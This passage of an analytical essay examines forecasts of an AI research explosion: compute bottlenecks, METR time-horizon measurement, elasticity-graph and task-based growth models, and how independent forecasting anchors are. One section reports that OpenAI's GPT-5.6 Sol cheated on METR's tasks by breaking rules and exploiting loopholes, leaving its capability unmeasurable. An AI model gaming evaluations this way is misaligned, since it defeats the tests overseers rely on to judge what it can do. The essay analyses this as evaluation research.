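Davidson argues that the choice between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in labour gives similar speed-ups, 2.8-fold at −0.2 and 3.2-fold at 0, but a thousandfold increase already gives substantially different ones, 10-fold and 32-fold. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

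Epoch researchers have since pointed out that compute remains a serious constraint even when ρ is 0. They give compute a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the effective return to research to about a third of r. Their estimates of r are generally not much above 1, and one based on OpenAI's growth is slightly below 1, so after this correction all of them are too low for an explosion. But they consider these estimates unreliable, partly because counting a company's staff and computers leaves out the outside research it learns from.

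### Can better algorithms supply more experiments?

One of Davidson's arguments would make the elasticity irrelevant. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. Both inputs to research then grow in proportion to S. Research effort therefore does too, whatever the value of σ, so an explosion requires only that r be above 1.

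This argument works if experiments on AI of a fixed ability remain useful. If researchers must experiment near the frontier, better algorithms don't increase N, because the company also uses them to train more capable models, which leaves the ratio K/T unchanged. The argument therefore depends on the same choice that separates Whitfill and Wu's two equations.

Davidson anticipated the near-frontier version and gave two answers. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, which would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's equation. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

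The second answer is good evidence against a compute bottleneck in the past, but weaker evidence about the future, because researchers may have been the scarcer input for most of that decade. A company with few researchers and plenty of compute for each can run somewhat fewer experiments with little effect on its progress. If AI made researchers abundant, a lack of compute could slow the same company down.

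### Experiments that could separate the answers

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare how much progress the teams make. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

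The managers' answers would help less than one might hope. The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming equal initial weights.

| Increase in labour | σ near 0 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100-fold | 1 | 3.7 | 10 | 35 |

If a manager said that doubling the researchers would raise output by 40%, that estimate would rule out an elasticity near zero but wouldn't distinguish 0.7 from 2.58. An experiment would need to vary labour at least tenfold to distinguish those two values, which is one reason to use AI labour in it.

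To tell whether progress depends on raw compute or near-frontier experiments, researchers would also have to vary the size of the model they are trying to improve. They could give several teams the same staff and compute, then have some look for improvements to a small model and others to one a hundred times larger. The teams should do about equally well if raw compute matters, but those working on the large model should make much less progress if near-frontier experiments do. A related test, which would measure x directly, would give some teams only small experiments and check whether the improvements they found still worked in a large training run.

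Companies could also publish how much compute they used for research and for training in each past year, which would replace the assumed ratio of one third. Data from a company that kept its training runs the same size for several years while compute got cheaper would be especially informative, because when T is constant, the extra term in the second equation becomes part of the constant and both equations give the same σ.

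### Modelling choices inside METR's measurements

Whitfill and Wu had to assume one of their main variables. METR measures its time horizons by testing AI systems, but the results still depend on assumptions. To get a system's 50% horizon, METR has to fit a curve relating the system's success to task length.

METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values, reduced recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier systems' horizons less. The difference probably arises because recent systems pass most of the tasks, so their 50% point lies near the longest tasks, where there are few data and the assumed shape of the curve matters more.

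A correction that mainly affects recent systems also changes the trend. If the horizon had grown from one hour to eight in a year, its doubling time would be four months. Reducing the last value by 20% makes it about four and a half months, even though no system has performed differently. That change is as large as the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates in April 2026. Most other reasonable changes to the statistical model keep the horizons within METR's published ranges, but those ranges are wide.

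Measured time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates were all twice the true times, a system that succeeded on half of these tasks would appear to have twice its true horizon. In a note on the method's limitations that month, METR (2026) published the view of one of its researchers that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

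A much larger problem appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the system breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours. R&D World reports that it was 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR discarded the cheating runs, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test.

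Each figure depends on an assumption about what Sol would have done without cheating, which the test did not show. The lowest figure assumes that Sol would have failed every time. Counting the runs as successes assumes that it would have passed, or that a result obtained by cheating is just as good. Discarding the runs assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. That is hard to check because discarding them removes the data for several of the longest tasks.

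METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and the highest is far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results. The normal rule is a sensible way to avoid rewarding cheating, but it gives roughly a lower limit on what Sol could do without cheating. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, so for a forecaster who expects a doubling every four months, the treatment of cheating changes Sol's position on the trend by about a year and a half.

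### Non-identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it would make the observed data equally likely, given suitable changes to the other assumptions. With M for a model's structure, x for its inputs and E for the evidence, this happens when

P(E | M₁, x₁) = P(E | M₂, x₂)

for two different combinations of structure and inputs. It causes a structural disagreement if the combinations also lead to different forecasts.

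Data can fail to separate two parameters without affecting the conclusion. In Whitfill and Wu's second equation, the weight α and the extrapolation factor x appear only in the constant term, so one could raise x and adjust α without changing the fit. Neither change affects the estimate of σ, and if σ is below 1, neither affects whether an explosion occurs.

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two equations is a more serious problem. The second fits the recorded data better, but its better fit depends on research compute, which they calculated from training compute by assuming a fixed ratio between the two. If the real ratio could have varied, the same headcounts, prices and training runs are compatible with either equation. Even a hundred times as many observations would not help if researchers still estimated research compute with that assumption. Sol's honest time horizon is non-identifiable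 for a similar reason, because its record contains no honest attempts at some of the most important tasks. METR could make it identifiable by closing the loopholes and running those tasks again.

Ordinary imprecision is a different problem from non-identifiability. The raw-compute estimate from 2020 onwards is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, and more company-years of the same kind would make it more precise if the equation is right. A wide confidence interval shows this imprecision, but the interval can be narrow even when non-identifiability is present, because statisticians calculate it after choosing the equation.

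Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by asking how much a small gain in AI's abilities raises research output today. A company could measure this without knowing the full production function. The result would help show whether AI research is currently self-reinforcing, but not how quickly the benefit would shrink once AI researchers vastly outnumbered the experiments they could run.

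## Putting rival models into one general model

A modeller can sometimes write a larger set of equations that contains both sides of a structural dispute, with each side as one value of a parameter. The smaller models are then nested in the larger one. Anna and Clara, for example, agree that the first tenfold increase in effective compute will take a year but disagree about how long the later ones will take. If d is the ratio between the length of one increase and the length of the one before it, three increases take

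1 + d + d²

years. With d at 1 this is Anna's model, and with d at ½ it is Clara's. If the next increase takes 0.8 years, the best estimate of d is 0.8, and both should expect all three to take about two years and five months. The measurement has turned their structural disagreement into an evidential one, and neither of them was right. But it settles the date only if d keeps the same value for the third increase, which is an assumption they now share.

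### A graph of elasticities

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published a general model of this kind for AI research. They draw it as a graph, with an arrow from one quantity to another whenever an increase in one helps to produce the other. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. (This is different from the elasticity of substitution.)

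The simplest graph is the growth law without any AI. The number of human researchers stays constant, and software efficiency, *S*, affects how much *S* improves each year. The elasticity of this link is *a*. If *a* is above 1, a 1% increase in *S* raises its yearly improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate of *S* keeps rising. In the growth law, *a* equals 1 − φ, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find.

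AI adds a loop with two links. Better software raises AI's capabilities with elasticity b, and more capable AI raises the yearly improvement in software with elasticity c. A 1% gain in software therefore raises capabilities by b%, which raises the yearly improvement by b × c%. The strength of a loop is the product of its links, and the strengths of separate loops add up. Software progress speeds up by itself, with no growth in compute or human labour, if

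a + b × c > 1

Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 1. If c is 0.3, the total is 0.8 and progress slows. If c is 0.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

### Recovering the simpler models

Setting c to zero removes AI from research and recovers the original growth law. The model of fully automated research is another special case. If better software only lets a company run more AI researchers, b × c equals λ, and the condition becomes 1 − φ + λ > 1. This is equivalent to r = λ/φ > 1, the familiar condition for a software intelligence explosion.

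The dispute over scarce compute also fits into the graph, as a disagreement about how the strength of one loop will change. When research needs both labour and compute, b × c equals λ times the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. How that elasticity changes as AI labour becomes abundant depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. It falls towards zero if σ is below 1, stays constant if σ is 1, and rises towards 1 if σ is above 1.

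Cunningham and colleagues add experimental compute, inference compute and data to the graph as possible bottlenecks. The condition for acceleration stays the same as long as the supply of these inputs is fixed. But a shortage of any of them can weaken b or c as AI improves, so a loop that is strong enough for acceleration today may not stay strong enough.

AI may also be good at improving only some of the software. If two processes each use half the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Making that process a thousand times as efficient would only about double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until someone improves the other process. In another version, they separate the capabilities that help with AI research from those that matter to the rest of the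 economy. Software progress can then accelerate with little effect on economic output, which is impossible in a model with a single measure of capability.

The graph can also include money. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data. Let y be the elasticity of output with respect to capabilities. Let t describe how strongly training compute and data together raise capabilities, and x how strongly experimental and inference compute together raise the yearly improvement in software. If each input grows in proportion to the money available, the condition becomes

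b × c/(1 − a) + y × t + b × y × x/(1 − a) > 1

The three terms represent AI's direct help with research, extra training compute and data, and extra compute for research. With a at 0.5, b and t at 1, c at 0.3, y at 0.2 and x at 0.6, the terms are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.24. In this example, software and the economy together produce acceleration, but neither would alone. If AI has no effect on output, y is zero and the condition reduces to the previous one.

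Output here can mean world output or a single AI company's revenue. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory behind this condition. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity (infinite growth in finite time) within six years.

The table shows roughly which links the main forecasting models include.

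| Model | AI's direct help with software research | Output pays for more compute or research |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | No | No |
| Davidson and Houlden | Yes | No |
| AI Futures Model | Yes | No |
| GATE | No | Yes |
| Full Takeoff Model | Yes | Yes |

The match isn't exact. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, for example, includes research on better chips, which Cunningham and colleagues leave out of their graph for later work. Someone who considers chip design the most important loop couldn't express that view by changing the strength of a link in the graph.

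### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human researchers, AI and experimental compute combine into a single quantity of research effort. The condition for AI's direct help then becomes

r × u × b > 1

where u is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capabilities. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

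They calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. They estimate b from the relation between training compute and index scores, assuming that better software has the same effect as more compute. This gives a value of about 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

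With r at 1, research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles, or progress will slow. So those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort. This requires u to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

Nobody has measured u directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and evidence that AI sped up engineers was inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold.

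Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. It also describes the staff's own work, while research needs compute as well. If that work accounts for half of research in a Cobb-Douglas formula, fourfold productivity only doubles output, and the estimate falls to about 4%. (The calculation also combines a survey about one system with the score of another.)

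But 9% is an average over more than a year, and u has probably been rising. If the first 12 points each added 5% and the last four each added 20%, the average would still be about 9%, although the latest gains would be well above the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, that the efficiency of all AI software, including training after the initial stage, improves tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below their 9%. The conclusion therefore depends on which published growth rate they use and on whether research effort has also grown faster than they assume.

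Spending data could provide a check on u. If companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs, u equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by a number describing how easily better AI can substitute for more AI. Older estimates put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. For u to reach 15%, running AI would have to take about half of all research spending if the number is 0.3, and even all of it would fall just short if the number is 0.15. Companies don't publish this share, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding AI's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

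In a note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, whose simulations produced an explosion in 49% of draws, objects to treating research labour as one quantity, because that would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that can't easily substitute for each other, and separates the share of tasks AI can do from how much work it does per unit of compute.

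Let f be the share of tasks AI can do, L the number of human researchers and X the amount of AI labour, measured in researchers. Total research effort R then has two limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L/(1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, for which Tadepalli uses 0.61. Even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort only about sixfold with half the tasks automated, or about 370-fold with 90% automated. Automating more tasks without making AI more efficient doesn't work either, because it spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

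As technology advances, X grows in proportion to A^η and the share left to humans shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), where A is the level of AI technology. Tadepalli combines this with the usual growth law. (He writes β where the growth law above has φ.) An explosion then requires both

λ × η > φ

and

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × φ

Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a return that must exceed 1. The lower of the two returns eventually determines whether progress accelerates, however high the other is.

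For efficiency, the return is the growth rate of AI's output per unit of compute divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli's central estimates give 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is just above the level required.

The return for capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and how far each is automated. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. He fits this fraction at about 60%. After removing the horizon growth that comes from more compute,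 he gets a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

This estimate is uncertain, partly because the 60% comes from a curve fitted to only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli fits the same curve to tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates about 30% of the remaining work, which would reduce the return to about 1.4. The median return in his simulations is 2.01, because the ranges for some inputs extend much further below their central values than above them.

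### How much of the difference comes from data?

Both papers require a number above 1 for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' values for r, u and b multiply to about 0.56, and Tadepalli's lower return is 1.07. Both calculations use growth rates for efficiency and research input, so one can swap those rates between the papers and leave everything else unchanged.

| | Cunningham and colleagues' growth rates | Tadepalli's growth rates |
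|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' condition | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Tadepalli's lower return | 1.00 | 1.07 |

The exchange moves each result by only 0.04 to 0.07, while changing the equations moves it by 0.44 to 0.47. The test is imperfect because Cunningham and colleagues use the efficiency of training AI, while Tadepalli mostly uses the efficiency of running it. The 0.56 also depends on the survey of Anthropic staff, which has no counterpart in Tadepalli's model. If AI had made the staff about 12 times as productive instead of four times, Cunningham and colleagues' result would be about 1.

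But most of the gap probably comes from asking different questions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is strong enough now, whereas Tadepalli's conditions describe what eventually happens as AI takes over more tasks. His equations can also be applied to the present. Suppose AI can already do more tasks than the company has compute for. Research effort then equals L + X, so a 1% gain in AI's efficiency raises research effort by 1% times AI's share of total labour. If AI supplied half of that labour, the strength of the loop would be half of 1.07, or about 0.54. This would match Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that progress isn't accelerating by itself, though Tadepalli's model would still predict that it eventually will.

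In this sense Tadepalli's model is a special case of the general one, with a prediction about how the loop's strength will change. He says that deriving elasticities from tasks takes more assumptions than measuring them directly, but makes better use of historical data. The models do differ structurally on whether the loops can compensate for each other over the long run. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a loop through cheaper inference, whose strength adds to that of the main loop. If cheaper inference doesn't help researchers improve training, the extra term is zero and the original condition applies. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, acceleration can't last unless the cost of running AI falls quickly enough.

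Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak. They cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point where their progress stalled means little.

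### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this kind of plateau. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but a robot can reach only those below a certain height. If q is the share within AI's reach, H is human search effort and G is AI search effort, the share of improvements still to find is

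q × e^(−H−G) + (1 − q) × e^(−H)

With q at 0.4, even unlimited AI effort finds only 40% of the improvements. Human researchers might also find 40%, but they would take some from every part of the tree. AI could then find 24 percentage points of the remaining 60%, but not the other 36. Agents could therefore still improve the program that people had worked on, but not the one that agents had already worked on.

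A model that describes progress with a single number, such as software efficiency, would predict the same future progress for both programs, because both have had the same number of improvements. Cunningham and Shetty need two numbers, one for the improvements left within AI's reach and one for those beyond it.

In their model, each new generation of AI produces a one-time jump in progress, after which people have to find the remaining improvements until a more capable system arrives. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like smooth growth. Two agents also contribute less than two people, because both agents look for the same easy improvements.

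AI can still improve itself in this model if the improvements it finds enable the next generation to find others that were out of reach. Progress sustains itself when a small increase in one generation's reach exposes enough new improvements to produce a larger increase in the next generation's reach. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond AI's current abilities, and the past growth rate of software efficiency doesn't show how many there are.

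The evidence from early 2026 fits this description fairly well. In a public competition to speed up NanoGPT's training, two improvements credited to AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, while Muon, a method developed by people, had saved 21%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Muon came in 2024, when there was more left to improve. In a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that worked, which together made training about 11% faster.

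Cunningham and Shetty also show how to fit their model into the standard growth law. The elasticity of human effort stays constant, while the elasticity of AI effort declines as agents use up what they can reach. The general graph can therefore represent apple-picking as a link that weakens and then recovers with each new system. But the measured strength of that link would depend on how much work agents had already done, so two companies with equally good software and the same AI could get different values.

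Unlike the other models, Apple-picking treats AI labour as plentiful, so the cost of running AI doesn't limit research, and it ignores the compute needed for experiments. A good test would have agents try to improve two programs that perform equally well, one previously improved only by people and the other mainly by agents. The agents should make much less progress on the second program if Cunningham and Shetty are right, and about equal progress on both if a single number is enough.

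### Strength today and strength later

An elasticity measured today doesn't determine its future value. Suppose labour and compute have equal weights in research, r is 1.5, and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. The loop then has a strength of 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, whatever the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity of substitution begins to affect the loop's strength as AI labour grows while compute stays fixed.

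| Elasticity of substitution | Strength now | Strength with 100 times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2.58 | 0.75 | 1.42 |

Repeated measurements could distinguish the three cases, because the strengths should start to diverge as AI does more research. The measurements would be most useful if made well before an acceleration might begin.

The general model's parameters can also be non-identifiable. Adding the economy to the model requires five new elasticities, and many combinations of them could reproduce the past growth of compute, revenue and capabilities, which have all risen together.

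Even the best-measured link has this problem. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how capabilities respond to software from how they respond to training compute. This works if capabilities depend on the product S × T, where T is training compute. But research by Hans Gundlach and others suggests that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider

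capabilities = min(S, T) × T

While S is below T, this gives the same results as S × T. If T stops growing and S catches up with it, further improvements in software have no effect, and the loop disappears. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs only because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they might find algorithms that made better use of smaller runs.

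### What the special cases all leave out

If several models all omit the same factor, combining them won't add it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) identifies a neglected parameter he calls the generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement takes. Most of the models assume that an improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. The graph shows how strong each link is but not how long it takes to act, so a loop that takes a year can look as strong as one that takes a day.

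Suppose AI's ability starts at 1 and improves at a yearly rate equal to its square. In a continuous model, it becomes infinite after one year. If each generation of AI instead takes a year to produce the next, ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but ability never becomes infinite in a finite time, as with the AI Futures Model's retraining delay. Ord proves that in a model with separate generations, a singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, however large the improvements are. He thinks it very unlikely that developers could make the generation time arbitrarily short.

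Ord also finds that the usual equations cannot produce some kinds of growth. When the yearly improvement is proportional to a power of A, growth is either at most exponential or leads to a singularity. But if the yearly improvement is A × log A, growth is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite in finite time. The elasticity is then 1 + 1/log A, which gets closer to 1 but stays above it. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration would therefore hold at every moment, although there would be no singularity. Tadepalli says his conditions for lasting acceleration and for a singularity are the same, but this equivalence depends on his equations.

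The standard models also assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, even with diminishing returns to each additional one. Trammell (2026), who co-wrote the September paper on the elasticity graph, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can usefully work at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million AI researchers need ways to divide up the work and combine what they find.

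Better tools can raise this limit, so its effect depends on how quickly they improve. If they keep up with the growth in the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If the tools improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without producing an explosion.

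Trammell thinks a lack of researchers was usually the tighter constraint in the past, so historical data provide little evidence about which case applies. Cunningham and colleagues' graph could represent the limit as a link that weakens when there are too many AI researchers, but it has no separate quantity for the tools that would raise the limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed length of time to work on the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT's training. Repeating this with better coordination tools would show how much those tools increase the number of agents that can usefully work together.

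## Agreement between models and tests against events

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used three kinds of evidence to estimate when an automated coder would arrive: time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, so the agreement struck him and made him somewhat more confident in his forecast. Whether it justifies that added confidence depends on how likely the three methods were to agree even if they were all wrong.

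### Three ways to place the automated coder

Each method, or anchor, sets the effective compute at which the automated coder arrives. The time-horizon anchor in the AI Futures Project's model extends METR's trend, so it still depends on the disputed choices of which curve to use and what time horizon to require.

Coding uplift is 1 when AI gives programmers no help, so the uplift anchor extrapolates the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a gain that doubles every five months, and a required uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

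log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

Counted from August 2026, this gives May 2028. The required uplift in the group's full model is 32, but using that number adds less than four months. The group gives this anchor the most weight partly because its target is much less uncertain than the required time horizon.

The present uplift is harder to estimate. METR (2026) found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025. In a later study, some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI (an uplift of about 1.2) and newly recruited ones took 4% less (about 1.04), though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks these uplifts are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the automated coder would arrive in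 spring 2030 if the present uplift is 1.04 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys at Anthropic, where reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer system, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. The surveys aren't quite comparable, since the earlier one covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool.

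The group argues that exaggeration by the staff would matter little unless it had grown over time. This is true if the staff exaggerated the gain by the same percentage in both surveys. But if they exaggerated their total speed by 20% both times, the true uplifts were 1.04 and 3.33, and the gain grew 56-fold instead of twelvefold. A constant bias can therefore distort the trend when the starting gain is small.

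The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is roughly a year's progress. The group expects revenue growth to slow, so it assumes a five- to sevenfold increase each year. It then guesses how much a company will be earning when it has an automated coder. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in that guess moves the predicted date of the automated coder by 15 months.

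### How independent are the anchors?

The anchors use different observations, so a flaw in METR's tasks would not affect a company's sales figures. Their agreement is some evidence that none of them is far off about where the threshold is.

But all three then use the same model, with the same data series for compute and research staff, to turn the threshold into a date. Suppose they imply waits of 20, 22 and 24 months at the present pace, and a chip shortage halves that pace after a year. The waits would become 28, 32 and 36 months. The anchors would still roughly agree, even though none of the original estimates accounted for the shortage.

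Each forecaster also chose the inputs for all three anchors. The AI Futures Project says its members may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo's uplift calculation gives almost exactly the mid-2028 date he had published in April. Parameters can easily seem more reasonable when they imply a familiar answer, though the match doesn't show that he worked backwards from the date.

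Statisticians have a simple way to express the effect of shared errors. If n estimates have equally large errors, and any two errors have a correlation of c, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent estimates. Three estimates with uncorrelated errors count as three. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.5, and with 0.8 as about 1.15. Nobody knows the correlation for the three anchors, since measuring it would take many forecasts with known outcomes.

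According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved his AGI median a year earlier when the two April 2025 versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model gave him dates only a year apart. Both versions made the same assumptions about how AI would speed up research, and their agreement did not show that the time-horizon version needed correcting. The correction later delayed that version's median by more than two years. Lifland had kept his own date later than the model's in case the model was wrong, which was a better precaution than adding a second version.

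Climate scientists have studied this problem with many more models. Modelling centres often borrow each other's code, and in 2013 Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman published a family tree of models based on how similar their simulated climates were. Models from the same centre, or with the same atmospheric component, tended to be close together on the tree. In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler had estimated that 24 climate models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

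Knutti and other colleagues later proposed reducing the weight of models that resemble each other. They divide each model's weight by

1 + the sum of exp(−(distance/D)²) over all the other models

Here distance measures how much two models' results differ, and D sets how close they must be to count as near-copies. Two identical models each get half the weight, so copying a model does not increase its total weight. However, this method may also reduce the weight of models that agree because they are all right. Climate scientists can partly check whether models are right against observed weather, so their weights also depend on how well each model reproduces past climate. AI forecasters have no record of past takeoffs for a similar check.

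### When data can separate two curves

An event favours one model over another to the extent that it was more likely under that model. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(E | M₁) / P(E | M₂)

If a forecaster considers two models equally plausible and then sees a result that was three times as likely under the first as under the second, the first model's probability rises from 50% to 75%. A result that was equally likely under both gives no reason to prefer either.

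Suppose AI's time horizon, the length of task it can do, is now one hour. Under an exponential curve, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Under a superexponential curve, the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before. The table shows both curves' predictions, and how strongly a measurement exactly on the superexponential curve would favour that curve over the exponential one if measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.4.

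| Months from now | Exponential horizon | Superexponential horizon | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.3 hours | 5.6 hours | 1.1 |
| 24 | 40 hours | 41 hours | 1.0 |
| 36 | 256 hours | 416 hours | 2.8 |
| 48 | 1,600 hours | 6,900 hours | About 9,900 |

The curves are nearly indistinguishable for the first two years. If an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, it arrives after 43 months on the superexponential curve and 49 on the exponential one. Strong evidence for one curve over the other therefore arrives at about the same time as the automated coder, too late to help anyone prepare. If measurements are typically off by a factor of two, the likelihood ratio after 48 months is only about 9, and METR's present tasks can't reliably measure horizons this long.

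A defender of the exponential curve could also shorten its doubling time after each surprising result. A fair test therefore averages the likelihood over all the doubling times the forecaster considered plausible beforehand.

To find out whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted eight growth curves to capability data, selecting the data points in four ways. Frequent releases can make progress look faster simply because they add more points, so one of the four methods fills in the days between record-setting systems with a straight line. Epoch's main conclusions were the same for all four methods.

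### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario contains enough dated predictions to compare with events. The project's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

The score depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. The individual results also vary a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical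 run of the old model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the group's published curve, which contained an error.

These results provide little evidence for or against the scenario's central claim that AI will set off a takeoff by automating AI research. The scenario assumed that AI was only slightly speeding up research in 2025, so someone who expected no takeoff could have made similar predictions by extending existing trends in compute, benchmark scores and revenue. The results are therefore about equally likely under both views, whatever the scenario's score.

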